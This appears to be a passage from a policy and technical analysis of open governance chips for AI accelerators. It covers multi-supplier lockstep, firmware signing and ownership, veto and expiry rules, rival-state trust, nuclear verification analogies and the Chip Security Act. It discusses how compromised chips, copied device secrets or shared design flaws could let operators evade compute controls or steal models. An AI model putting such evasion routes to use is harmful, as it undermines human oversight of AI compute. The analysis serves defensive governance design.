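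Data centres also have replaceable parts that could hold a separate chip. Server makers have a standard for plug-in control modules, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's NVL72 racks use the standard's electrical connections with a slightly smaller module. These modules aren't on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed them false readings. Network cards are better placed, and Amazon already replaces Nvidia's cards in its NVL72 systems with another maker's, which is good evidence that different companies can supply them. An interlock on a network card would still need a faster process, though.

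### What several makers protect against

Having several suppliers protects buyers if one factory closes or one government blocks exports. The effect on security depends on whether chips from different makers are in separate machines or the same one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each maker independently has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. If two makers each supply half of a country's governance blocks, there is a 9.75 per cent chance that at least one is compromised and a 0.25 per cent chance that both are. Compared with using a single supplier, this helps an attacker who needs only one bad chip, for example to steal a model, but hinders one who needs to evade the rules on every accelerator, because that requires both makers to be compromised.

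Processors from different makers could also share one device and run the same instructions. A device with two processors would lock if their outputs differed, as in the scheme for rival blocs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a device with three could follow the majority. Engineers use a similar arrangement, called lockstep, to catch random faults in safety equipment. OpenTitan also runs two Ibex processors in lockstep, but the same foundry makes both and could alter them in the same way.

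If p is the chance that a maker is compromised, a system in which two processors must both agree gives a false permit with probability p². With three processors and a majority vote, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The table uses p = 5 per cent and assumes that compromised processors work together and can either permit forbidden work or block permitted work.

| Arrangement | Permits forbidden work | Blocks permitted work |
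|---|---|---|
| One processor | 5% | 5% |
| Two, both must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three, two must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three, all must agree | 0.01% | 14.3% |

A second processor makes a false permit 20 times less likely but almost doubles the chance that someone can shut the accelerator down. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk of sabotage in a footnote. Sabotage may be as serious as cheating for a government that depends on its accelerators. Majority voting reduces both risks but requires a third processor. It looks like the best of these arrangements if three sufficiently independent makers exist.

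Independence is the weakest assumption. Two foundries might receive netlists from the same synthesis tool, or two makers might license their noise source from the same supplier. A compromised tool or supplier could affect both chips. But two makers compromised by rival governments wouldn't necessarily help each other, and the deception would work only if both chips gave the same false answer at the same moment. The 0.25 per cent could therefore be too high or too low, even if 5 per cent were right for each maker.

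Some outputs will differ even when every chip is working correctly. Each chip has its own secret keys, so their signatures differ, and chips made on different processes may finish at different times. The device should compare decisions, such as whether a licence is valid, and require a separate signature from each processor. If the processors recheck random samples of the accelerator's work, they have to agree on the samples without letting one of them control the choice.

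A compromised comparison circuit would defeat the arrangement. With two processors, designers could avoid a complicated comparison circuit by giving each processor its own switch and wiring the switches in series, so that the accelerator runs only when both are closed. Majority voting needs a somewhat larger network of switches. In both designs, the switches need protection from the accelerator's owner.

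Comparing outputs doesn't stop a chip from leaking data. A compromised processor could give only correct answers while leaking a developer's secrets through its power use or radio emissions. If two processors both see the data, the chance that at least one is compromised is again 9.75 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for one. Using more makers therefore makes results harder to falsify but can make a model easier to steal.

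### Flaws that every version shares

These calculations leave out flaws in the published design. If the RTL or the boot ROM contains a flaw, every foundry will reproduce it, and equivalence checking will confirm that the result matches the design. For example, chips from two foundries with Caliptra's flawed boot ROM could both run altered firmware and report the approved version, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong.

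Suppose there is a further chance c that the common design has a flaw an attacker can use against every version. The chance of a false permit with two processors becomes

c + (1 − c)p²

If c is 1 per cent and p is still 5 per cent, the chance of a false permit when two processors must agree is about 1.25 per cent, five times the figure without the shared flaw. For three processors with majority voting, it is about 1.7 per cent. Even if ten processors from ten foundries all had to agree, it would still be 1 per cent. After the second processor, reducing c would prevent far more false permits than adding another foundry.

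Some shared flaws may still be harder to exploit on two chips than on one. An attacker with a laser has to find the vulnerable spot on each layout, and a laser setting that works on one process may not work on another. These differences don't protect against a flaw in software or logic that the attacker can exploit with the same sequence of commands on both chips.

Separate teams could write different RTL from the same specification, as the rival blocs would. A coding mistake in one version would then be less likely to appear in the other, although a mistake in the specification would still affect both. But reviewers would have two designs to examine, and equivalence checking between them would be much less useful, because it usually depends on matching registers that independently written designs may not share.

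## Who controls the keys and the updates of an open governance chip?

The person or company that holds the private key for signing firmware can replace an open governance chip's rules without touching the hardware. Every correctly built copy of the chip, whichever foundry made it, will run any firmware that carries the right signature. The published design shows how the chip checks signatures, but the key that makes them stays private. Anyone who knows a chip's device secret can sign false statements in that chip's name.

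### The silicon creator and the silicon owner

OpenTitan divides control between a silicon creator and a silicon owner. Its *Identities and Root Keys* defines the creator as whoever manufactures, packages and tests the chip and gives it its first identity. Several companies can share this role. According to *Ownership Transfer*, the owner is whoever may sign the code that the chip then runs.

MacDonald and colleagues describe how Earl Grey starts up:

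1. The ROM checks the next stage, called ROM_EXT, against the silicon creator's public keys in one-time-programmable memory.
2. ROM_EXT checks the owner's firmware and restricts its access to the chip's most sensitive parts.
3. The owner's firmware runs. It can ask ROM_EXT to change some settings, including who owns the chip.

The silicon creator therefore has more power than the silicon owner, because it can sign a new ROM_EXT that treats the owner's firmware differently.

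Ownership can change hands. In OpenTitan's draft protocol, each owner has a main key that signs a configuration file. The file lists the owner's other keys, which unlock the chip, complete a transfer or sign firmware. A sale works as follows:

1. The seller signs an unlock command containing a random number from the chip, so that nobody can reuse an old command.
2. The chip restarts and accepts a new configuration, either from anyone or only from a buyer the seller has named.
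3. The buyer writes a configuration with its own keys and loads its own firmware.
4. If the firmware starts correctly, the buyer signs a final command and the chip locks to its new owner.

A chip can change owners without the manufacturer's help, and the manufacturer can't interfere. Under the *Ownership Transfer* specification, the manufacturer (the "silicon creator") may endorse a buyer for a chip that is already unlocked, but it can't unlock the chip.

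Google says this helps owners move away from "co-signing", in which another party must also approve their firmware, and gives them full control of their update schedule. That benefits a company buying an ordinary security chip. But the operator of a governance block, the company that bought and runs the accelerators, must not be able to install firmware that the rule-makers haven't approved or delay an update that tightens the rules.

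### What would have to change in the design

The rule-makers could become the silicon owner, leaving the operator with only physical possession. OpenTitan already partly supports this through its "Fixed Owner" mode, in which the factory assigns the chip to one owner and disables transfers. This would prevent the operator from taking over the chip, but the silicon creator could still replace the rule-makers because it signs ROM_EXT, which contains the owner's keys.

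An OpenTitan owner can list several firmware keys, but the firmware needs a valid signature from only one of them. If three governments each added a key, any one of them could approve firmware without the others.

OpenTitan suggests that an owner could store its main key offline, in a hardware security module that works only when several people authorise its use. The same setup could protect the firmware keys. The chip would still check one ordinary signature, so its logic wouldn't need to change. But every government would have to trust the module and believe that nobody had copied the key.

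Petrie and Aarne put the check in the chip instead. Their pseudocode hashes the proposed firmware and examines its signatures. It ignores signatures from unknown parties and repeats from the same party, then accepts the firmware once it has counted k valid signatures from a list of n parties. Without the rule against repeats, one party could submit its signature k times.

This check would have to run in the ROM, because if it ran in ROM_EXT, the silicon creator could remove it by signing a different ROM_EXT. But any mistake in the check would then be permanent.

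| Function | OpenTitan | A block that binds its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Approving ROM_EXT | Silicon creator | Several rule-makers, with the check in ROM |
| Approving later firmware | Any one of the owner's firmware keys | Several rule-makers for the code that checks the rules |
| Transferring control | The current owner decides | Disabled, or approved by the rule-makers |
| Lowest permitted version of the owner's firmware | The owner can reset it | It can only go up |
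| Expiry of firmware | Not part of the ownership protocol | A protected clock and a rule for what happens at expiry |

The operator might still need to run its own software on the chip, for example to manage a server. ROM_EXT already limits what an owner's firmware can access, so a governance block could use similar limits to prevent the operator's software from accessing the code that checks the rules.

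### Who could copy the device secret?

OpenTitan derives a chip's identity from a root key in its one-time-programmable memory. In simplified form, the key manager computes

creator root key = KDF(root key, hardware secret | ROM hash | chip state | device number | settings hash)

where KDF is a one-way function for making new keys and | joins values together. The silicon creator supplies both the root key and the hardware secret, which is one of the constants it adds before tape-out. The key manager uses the result to make the creator identity, a key pair that proves the chip is genuine.

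OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes two ways to create the secrets. In the injection process, a factory-floor server with a hardware security module generates them, encrypts them for one chip and sends them to it. In the self-generated process, the chip creates them from its own noise source and exports only a public key. The server then signs a certificate for that key.

Whoever controls the server that injects secrets into the chips could copy all of them. Having each chip generate its own secrets is safer because they never have to leave the chip, but it depends on an unpredictable noise source and trustworthy provisioning firmware. The chip hides its secrets from software only after provisioning ends, so malicious firmware could leak them before then. The chip checks the firmware's signature, but whoever signed it must still be trusted.

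OpenTitan's design doesn't rely on the foundry or the company that packages and tests the chips to keep secrets. It does assume that they won't work together to defeat the check that a chip is genuine, which uses a key shared between the chip and the server that signs chip certificates. If the two companies worked out that key, they could send the server a public key made on an ordinary computer, and the server would sign a valid certificate for a chip that didn't exist.

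In OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the silicon creator's certificate authority normally signs the certificate for the chip's identity. The chip can instead sign its own certificate, in which case verifiers look up its public key in a trusted registry. The silicon creator can also publish a list of revoked certificates. If inspectors relied on that list, the silicon creator could make them reject a legitimate chip without defeating the attestation check.

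An observer at the factory could check the hash of the provisioning firmware, watch the server and compare the number of certificates with the number of working chips. But copying a secret leaves no trace, so even if a chip proves it has its key by answering a challenge correctly, someone else may have a copy. The observer also can't tell whether someone copied the certificate authority's key before observation began. Governments could limit the damage by keeping their own copies of the registry and rejecting any chip that wasn't registered when it left the factory.

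Ownership transfer could help because the chip generates a fresh random secret for its new owner, who can then certify the identity based on that secret. A copy of the factory secrets wouldn't be enough to recreate that identity. The governments could therefore enrol the chips together after manufacture and rely on the silicon creator's certificate only once, to confirm that each chip was genuine. However, firmware updates change the identity, so the governments would need a way to renew their certificates without relying on the factory's keys again.

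### Three blocs with one signing key each

Suppose three blocs each hold one signing key and the chip requires k signatures for an update. Then k blocs can approve a hostile update, and 4 − k blocs can block an urgent repair. Raising k makes hostile updates harder to approve but urgent repairs easier to block.

| Signatures required | Who can approve a hostile update | Who can block an urgent repair | If one bloc loses its key |
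|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any one bloc | Only all three together | Either remaining bloc can approve updates |
| Two of three | Any two blocs | Any two blocs | Both remaining blocs must agree |
| Three of three | Only all three together | Any one bloc | No further updates are possible |

With one-of-three approval, any bloc can fix a flaw immediately. But the rules would hardly bind anyone, because a bloc could also approve firmware that frees its own accelerators from them, and so could anyone who stole one key.

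Two-of-three approval works well if the blocs distrust one another equally. But if A and B are allies, they can approve any update over C's objection. Aarne and Petrie warn that a controlling group could slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. C's operators could refuse to install such an update, but this would protect them only if their chips kept working without it.

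Three-of-three approval prevents that kind of alliance but lets any one bloc veto a fix. If C finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, it can exploit the flaw and refuse to sign the fix. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar case in which only one state escapes the rules. They think even the possibility could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

One compromise is to require two signatures for repairs and three for new rules. Petrie and Aarne allow for different thresholds, but the chip can't check whether a piece of firmware is really a repair, so A and B could label a new restriction as a security fix. The compromise works better for settings that the chip can check mechanically, such as a computing limit that must stay within a fixed range.

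Petrie and Aarne also allow an update to change the list of signers or the number required. If two signatures were enough for that, A and B could use one update to remove C permanently. Changes to the list should therefore need all three signatures, even if other updates need only two.

### Vetoes, votes and expiry dates

For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a small number of major states or blocs should all sign each rule change. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Adding approvers gives more protection against abuse, but it slows decisions and lets the most risk-tolerant state block stricter rules.

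The main alternative is a supermajority vote, in which states could have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block an update on its own. If an update needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, not the n − k they give. For example, if an update needs two of three votes, a state with one vote can't stop the other two.

Each firmware version would expire, so that operators couldn't ignore the next one. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of one month instead of three while the firmware is new and likely to need fixes. The chip would need a secure clock or a counter of its working cycles. With a counter, an operator could leave a chip idle and save its remaining cycles for later, so Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of how chips are used.

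Expiry makes a veto much more powerful. In the three-bloc example, if C refused to sign any new version, every accelerator would lock within three months. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. C could then no longer shut everything down alone, although any two blocs still could. But if C vetoed the fix for a flaw it was exploiting, A and B would still have to keep running the flawed version or let their own chips lock as well.

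Extensions also create a new way to cheat. Suppose all three blocs approve a stricter firmware version, but A secretly extends the old one and keeps using it in some of its data centres. A can do this alone if an extension needs only one signature, but needs an accomplice if it requires two. Inspectors could also use attestation to check the firmware version on every chip, but A might claim that some chips were lost in transit after moving them to a secret data centre.

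Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each bloc's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and does not sign conflicting approvals. This could work, but they leave the details to future research. The scheme requires that no copy of the key exist outside such processors. A bloc would want a backup in case the processor failed, and the backup would have to share the same record of past signatures.

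### A fallback that nobody can revoke

When its firmware expires, a chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. This ruleset is a set of permissions that no later update can remove, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The chip might allow any computation in a small cluster with limited network bandwidth, or keep running AI models that the authorities had already approved as safe.

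A baseline would make a veto or the loss of a vote less dangerous, because a state could continue ordinary work under the old permissions. If the baseline covered most uses other than AI research, the system might not need extensions. Major states would probably still object to losing advanced research indefinitely.

The baseline's limits are hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline leaves little for later rules to control, while a very restrictive one is almost the same as having none. If the baseline has a security flaw, nobody can fix it without the users' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of FlexHEG, so the first blocks might have to lock when their firmware expires.

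Another option is a ratchet, under which rules could only become looser. This would be simple to build, since operators could choose whether to install each update and would accept only those that gave them more freedom. It would protect them from new restrictions but also let them refuse security fixes. The original rules would have to be strict enough to cover dangers that nobody had yet recognised.

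### Who could abuse a shut-off power?

Operating licences give the issuing authority more direct power than general rules do, because it can refuse one company while licensing its competitors. A government might use this power against a political opponent's business. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the danger and suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop working only if all of them refused.

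That protects users from a single hostile government but makes the licences worse at enforcing the rules. Aarne and Petrie also want to deny licences to missing chips, so a state that reports a loss can show that nobody is using them. If that state can issue valid licences itself, its rivals have no reason to be reassured. It could also keep its chips on old firmware, because in their scheme the licence sets the lowest version a chip may run. Signing hardware that kept a reliable record of every licence would help, but only if rivals could inspect the record.

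A location rule leaves less room for favouritism. The chip could lock unless it was close enough to an approved landmark server. Whoever ran the server could lock all the chips in an area but couldn't single out one company's. A government could still abuse this power if all of a rival's data centres were in the same region.

The safest arrangement for users is a block that only verifies what they did and cannot stop them. Aarne and Petrie point out that users would know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. That freedom may be limited in practice, because their proposal relies on the threat of retaliation to make states keep providing proof. But retaliation would be a separate decision that other people could see and oppose, whereas an expired licence stops the accelerator automatically.

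Aarne and Petrie propose limiting enforcement to specialised AI chips, excluding personal devices, and having participating states write protections against abuse into law. These measures would help, though a government that wanted to abuse the system might be able to change those laws. A requirement for foreign signatures on new rules would be harder for such a government to get around.

Their broader reply is that governments worried enough to build such a system would seek control over AI chips anyway, and that FlexHEG could make this control more private, transparent and multilateral. This is a reasonable argument for FlexHEG over monitoring by one government, but a less convincing one for including a shut-off power. With that power, a government that now has to send inspectors or obtain a court order could instead decline to renew a licence.

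## Would rival governments accept a shared open design?

Rules about who signs updates matter only if rival governments agree to put the same kind of block in their accelerators. No two rival governments have yet shared a chip that enforces rules on both. The closest evidence comes from security chips in PCs, instruments for nuclear inspections and recent disputes over Nvidia's accelerators.

### Three routes to a common design

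Aarne and Petrie expect governments to create an international body, which would probably start with a stopgap standard built from existing technology. They say governments could develop the permanent standard by building trust in an existing design, designing a new one together, or having each bloc supply overlapping parts.

Adapting an existing design is probably the fastest and cheapest route. Aarne and Petrie are wary of commercial security modules, because companies design them against weaker attackers, rush them to market and sell them to buyers who can't judge their security. Manufacturers also tie them closely to their own processors, so a government couldn't easily require another company to copy only the security part. OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid much of this, and governments or philanthropists could add to their limited resources. But a rival government would still be accepting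 other people's design choices, many of them made at American companies.

Britain's experience with Huawei shows the limits of reviewing someone else's finished product. From 2010 the Chinese company paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where vetted staff read the source code of its network equipment for the British authorities. The staff found real flaws, but in 2019 the centre's oversight board could still offer only limited assurance, partly because nobody could reliably match the software in use to the code the staff had read. A year later Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, mainly because US sanctions had disrupted the company's chip supply, a problem that reviewing code couldn't solve.

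Designing a new block together would better address suspicions about the designers' motives, and each side could specify the attackers it fears. But it would take years, and the block would start with no record of use.

Overlapping components suit governments that can't work together at all. The blocs could run two guarantee processors whose outputs must match, and each bloc could also design the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then have a strong reason to make enclosures that the other can't open. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend exchanging guarantee processors in this way, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

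Governments can adopt existing designs for some components and develop others jointly. Aarne and Petrie expect existing designs to work best for firmware and logic, which reviewers can check after the fact, and joint development to work best for physical defences, where existing products may prove too weak. That seems right, though rival governments would then have to do the most difficult engineering together.

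### Keeping the trusted device outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification that depends less on any single chip. The working paper for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 expert interviews and sets out six ways for states to check one another's large-scale AI work. Only one uses security features inside the accelerator. These features offer the fullest view of what a chip does, but Baker and colleagues see severe security problems with them, including untrusted suppliers.

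Their answer includes open designs, but these still need to be developed. Their list of research needs includes well-vetted open-source hardware for secure boot, tamper-proofing and confidential computing (which protects data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it), as well as a way to check whether a scanned layout matches the source code. Someone would then have to persuade the makers of leading AI chips to adopt the designs.

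The alternative is to attach devices that both sides have vetted. One type taps the network between accelerators, and Baker and colleagues count FlexHEG as an example. Another measures physical quantities such as power use, and a small trusted cluster then checks whether the declared work accounts for the measured total. Both types could work with existing accelerators. The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

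Baker and colleagues intend each method to provide meaningful evidence on its own, so governments that couldn't agree on an embedded block could still start with the others. It will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until much more research is done. The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but how well they would work is uncertain. The proposals also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they wouldn't catch a thief who needs only one altered chip to steal a model.

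### What TPM 2.0 settled with China

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip in most business PCs that stores keys and measurements of the start-up software. Its early versions relied on the American algorithms RSA and SHA-1. In 2007 China's cryptography agency published a specification for an alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). It did a similar job with Chinese algorithms, now known as SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption.

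TPM 2.0, which became an international standard in 2015, no longer fixes the algorithms. Each algorithm has a number, and a command includes the number of the one it needs, such as 0x000B for SHA-256 or 0x0012 for SM3. The chip can also keep a separate set of measurement registers for each hash function. When a piece of firmware *m* loads, a register *R* in each set changes to

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(m))

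where H is that set's hash function and ‖ joins two values. One chip can therefore keep parallel records of the same start-up, and an American and a Chinese verifier can each read the record that uses the algorithm they trust.

This largely settled the argument about algorithms and gave software a common set of commands. Nationz, a Chinese company, makes TPM 2.0 chips, so a Chinese buyer can follow the international standard without a foreign supplier. But China kept developing its own technology, including a "trusted platform control module" that starts before the main processor and checks its firmware.

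The TPM 2.0 standard could leave computer owners to decide whose silicon to trust, because a TPM mainly serves its owner. A governance block, however, is useful only if the owner's rival trusts it. If American data centres used American blocks and Chinese data centres used Chinese ones, a common standard would let the blocks exchange signed statements, but neither government would have much reason to believe the other's statements.

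### Instruments that both sides of a nuclear inspection can trust

Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem. A measurement that proves an object is a warhead can also reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is an instrument that takes the sensitive measurement but shows only a yes or no, such as a green or red light. The host, who owns the warhead, needs to know that the instrument reveals nothing else, and the inspector needs to know that the result is genuine.

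In 2007, Britain and Norway began working on an instrument to check for weapons-grade plutonium by analysing gamma rays with a germanium detector. Specialists from both countries designed it together, so neither country had to trust an instrument supplied by the other. The two countries also rehearsed an inspection in which Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power.

The British-Norwegian project shows that a country can help design an instrument without learning the secrets it protects. But the two countries are allies, and their device performs one fixed check, whereas a governance block needs updates. The United States and Russia, which are rivals, worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency to develop similar instruments between 1996 and 2002, but never used them to verify an agreement.

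Even with a joint design, someone has to build the instrument, and either side might alter it. The inspector can't take the instrument home after the measurement, because it may contain secrets. The host won't accept one that the inspector has just had alone in a laboratory. Random selection gets around this:

1. The two sides make several identical instruments, for example ten, and keep them under joint seal.
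2. The inspector draws one at random for the measurement and several others to take apart at home.
3. The host can also draw some, to look for hidden transmitters or memory.
4. Both sides watch while the chosen instrument makes the measurement. Afterwards it stays with the host.

The instruments are assigned by a random draw, so nobody knows in advance which will measure the warhead and which will go to the inspector's laboratory. A host who rigs one instrument out of ten has only a one in ten chance that it measures the warhead, and rigging more makes it more likely that a rigged one ends up in the laboratory. The draw has to be fair, so the two sides might throw dice in front of each other.

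Aarne and Petrie use the same idea when they assign chips to testers and customers at random. But the nuclear instrument works for only a few minutes, under joint supervision. A governance block spends years in the host's building, and random selection at the factory can't protect it from later changes. Inspectors could also pick some of the blocks in use at random and take them away. The host would want to erase any secrets first, which would also erase altered firmware, so the inspectors would mostly be looking for physical changes. Putting the blocks on removable cards would make this much cheaper, since nobody would have to give up an accelerator.

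### Why two physicists used a processor from 1975

*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), by Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, describes a prototype information barrier built around the 6502, the processor of the Apple II home computer. Nobody expected these chips to be used in warhead inspections when they were made, so nobody had a reason to plant a backdoor for that purpose. Both sides can also buy them second-hand.

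The 6502 is also simple enough to inspect. It has about 3,500 transistors, with features several micrometres wide, and enthusiasts have reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs. Caliptra has roughly 10,000 times as many transistors.

A governance block can't run on a 6502, which has no secure place to store a key and is far too slow to encrypt an accelerator's traffic. Newly made chips would also lack the protection of having been made before anyone had a reason to tamper with them. But governments could follow Kütt and Glaser's other argument and choose a manufacturing process that all of them can inspect, even if it performs worse. This is another reason to make the root of trust a separate chip on an old process.

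### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is an accelerator that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US limits on exports to China. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales could resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence.

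Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Its chief security officer then published an essay under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." (quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*).

Nvidia had no way to prove this. China's regulators couldn't read the design, and even with the full source code, they would still have had to check that the silicon matched it. A proposal in Washington was enough to make the accusation plausible, without any evidence from the chip itself. A government that wants to add controls to closed chips should expect the same reaction, whether or not the controls exist yet.

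China may have had other motives, such as steering its companies towards domestic chips. Washington later agreed to license a faster chip, the H200, for China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If Beijing mainly wanted to replace Nvidia, publishing the design wouldn't have changed its position.

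An open design also can't resolve objections to what a feature is meant to do. Even if reviewers confirmed that a published shut-off mechanism works as specified, China could still refuse to let Washington hold the key. An open design would help most with a hardware block that only verifies, because the main fear there is hidden functions.

### The Chip Security Act

The American bill that adds to these suspicions isn't law yet. The original version, from May 2025, required "chip security mechanisms" in advanced AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A July draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) accepts several kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits, certifications by American companies, and location checks through a trusted landmark server.

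The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably reveal diversion, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that the bill's "periodic" audits needn't be random, so an owner could hide the evidence before an auditor arrives.

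Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already contained it and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. But two days later, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described the bill as still under consideration for that version. Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate who sees up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass.

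The Chip Security Act would create a much weaker power than China's regulator feared. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in it requires a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different concern, that mandatory location features could give attackers a way in.

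Industry has made conflicting statements about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do it, though never in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify their chips' identity and location with its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

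When Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it said it planned to publish the source code of the software that customers install. Customers could then see what information the software sends, but they still couldn't check the closed firmware and silicon that supply that information.

Foster plans to go further next year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that his next bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and the processor would have to verify the licence before going online. This resembles Petrie's licensing design, except that one government would presumably issue all the licences.

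Location tracking could give manufacturers practice with attestation at scale, and Aarne and Petrie think a later agreement might reuse such technology. But location tracking is also a tool of American export policy. If Chinese officials first encounter governance hardware as a means of enforcing sanctions against them, they may be less willing to consider a shared version.

### What the United States and China are discussing

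The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but not about verification on chips. China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that they had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that they had agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another round in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that Bessent gave before the leaders met in Shenzhen that month: opening the incident channel, preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control.

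After the meeting, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

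An incident channel needs little verification, because a government can act on a warning without proof that it is complete. Limits on AI development would need far more verification. The talks could lead to such limits, and an agreement on how to test models might eventually require evidence of which model a data centre is running. So far, neither government has publicly asked for anything that a shared governance block would provide.

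China's consent is essential because it has its own chip industry. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that FlexHEG could not stop a country with independent chip production from making accelerators without it. Controls on Nvidia's exports become less effective as Chinese companies replace Nvidia, and only an agreement with Beijing could put governance circuitry in Chinese accelerators. An open design has an advantage here because Chinese companies could build it into their own chips without licensing American technology.

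### Can engineers legally share the design?

Publishing a design removes one legal obstacle to sharing it with rival countries. The US Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Published encryption code is treated similarly, and since 2021 its publishers have had to notify the US government only if the cryptography is non-standard. A Chinese engineer can therefore download OpenTitan's RTL without an American licence.

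The exclusion doesn't cover everything that goes into a chip. Foundries' design kits and lowRISC's members-only documents could need a licence if American rules otherwise apply to them. The same problem would arise if a block's logic were published but the details of its tamper sensors were shared only among governments, because those details wouldn't count as published.

American engineers also need a licence to support chip production at certain advanced Chinese factories, even if all the technology involved is public. A root of trust made on an old process would probably avoid that rule, unless the factory was on an American blacklist for another reason. An agreement could include exemptions, but both governments would have to write them before the engineers could start.

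RISC-V, the open instruction set that OpenTitan's Ibex processor uses, has already caused a dispute over sharing open designs with a rival country. The organisation that maintains it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members worried about politics. In 2023 American lawmakers from both parties urged the government to restrict cooperation with China on RISC-V, and one proposed requiring an export licence for it. Such a restriction could stop American and Chinese engineers from fixing the same code, even though the published standard would remain available. Their versions would then diverge until an audit of one revealed little about the other.

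### Using two countries' cryptography in one block

National rules on cryptography would also complicate a shared design. US federal agencies must use FIPS-validated cryptographic modules. China requires approved commercial cryptography in many important systems, in practice SM2, SM3 and SM4. OpenTitan has hardware for AES and the American SHA hash functions. Its programmable accelerator for large-number arithmetic could probably run SM2, but fast SM3 and SM4 would need new circuits.

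The simplest solution is to let each country use its own algorithms, as TPM 2.0 does. For a governance block it would be better to require both, so that a secret weakness in one country's algorithm wouldn't be enough to defeat the block. Firmware would need a valid signature under each standard, and a forger would have to break both. The block could also join two hashes of the firmware *m* into a single fingerprint:

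F(m) = SHA-256(m) ‖ SM3(m)

An attacker who wanted to substitute different firmware with the same fingerprint would have to match both halves at once. For DICE, the chip could hold two independent device secrets, U₁ and U₂, and compute

CDI = HMAC_SHA-256(U₁, F(m)) ⊕ HMAC_SM3(U₂, F(m))

Someone who could predict one half of this expression still couldn't predict the result without the other half.

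This protects against bad algorithms but not against a bad noise source or a copied secret. It also adds circuits that reviewers must check and engineers must protect against side-channel attacks. Certification bodies in both countries would have to accept a module that depends on the other country's algorithms, which may be harder than the engineering.

### Unequal laboratories

The nuclear procedure for random selection depends on each side being able to recognise an altered instrument after taking it home. Governments differ greatly in how well they can do this for chips. A country with advanced electron microscopes and experienced reverse engineers can find changes that another country would miss, so it also knows which changes it could make without getting caught. It would also learn more about how to attack the block.

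A joint laboratory would reduce the gap in rival governments' ability to inspect the chip, although the stronger side might not want to reveal its best methods. Governments could instead hire private laboratories, but many of these are in countries allied with one side. Making the chip with an older manufacturing process would help the weaker side most, because inspecting it would take less skill and equipment.

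### Countries outside both blocs

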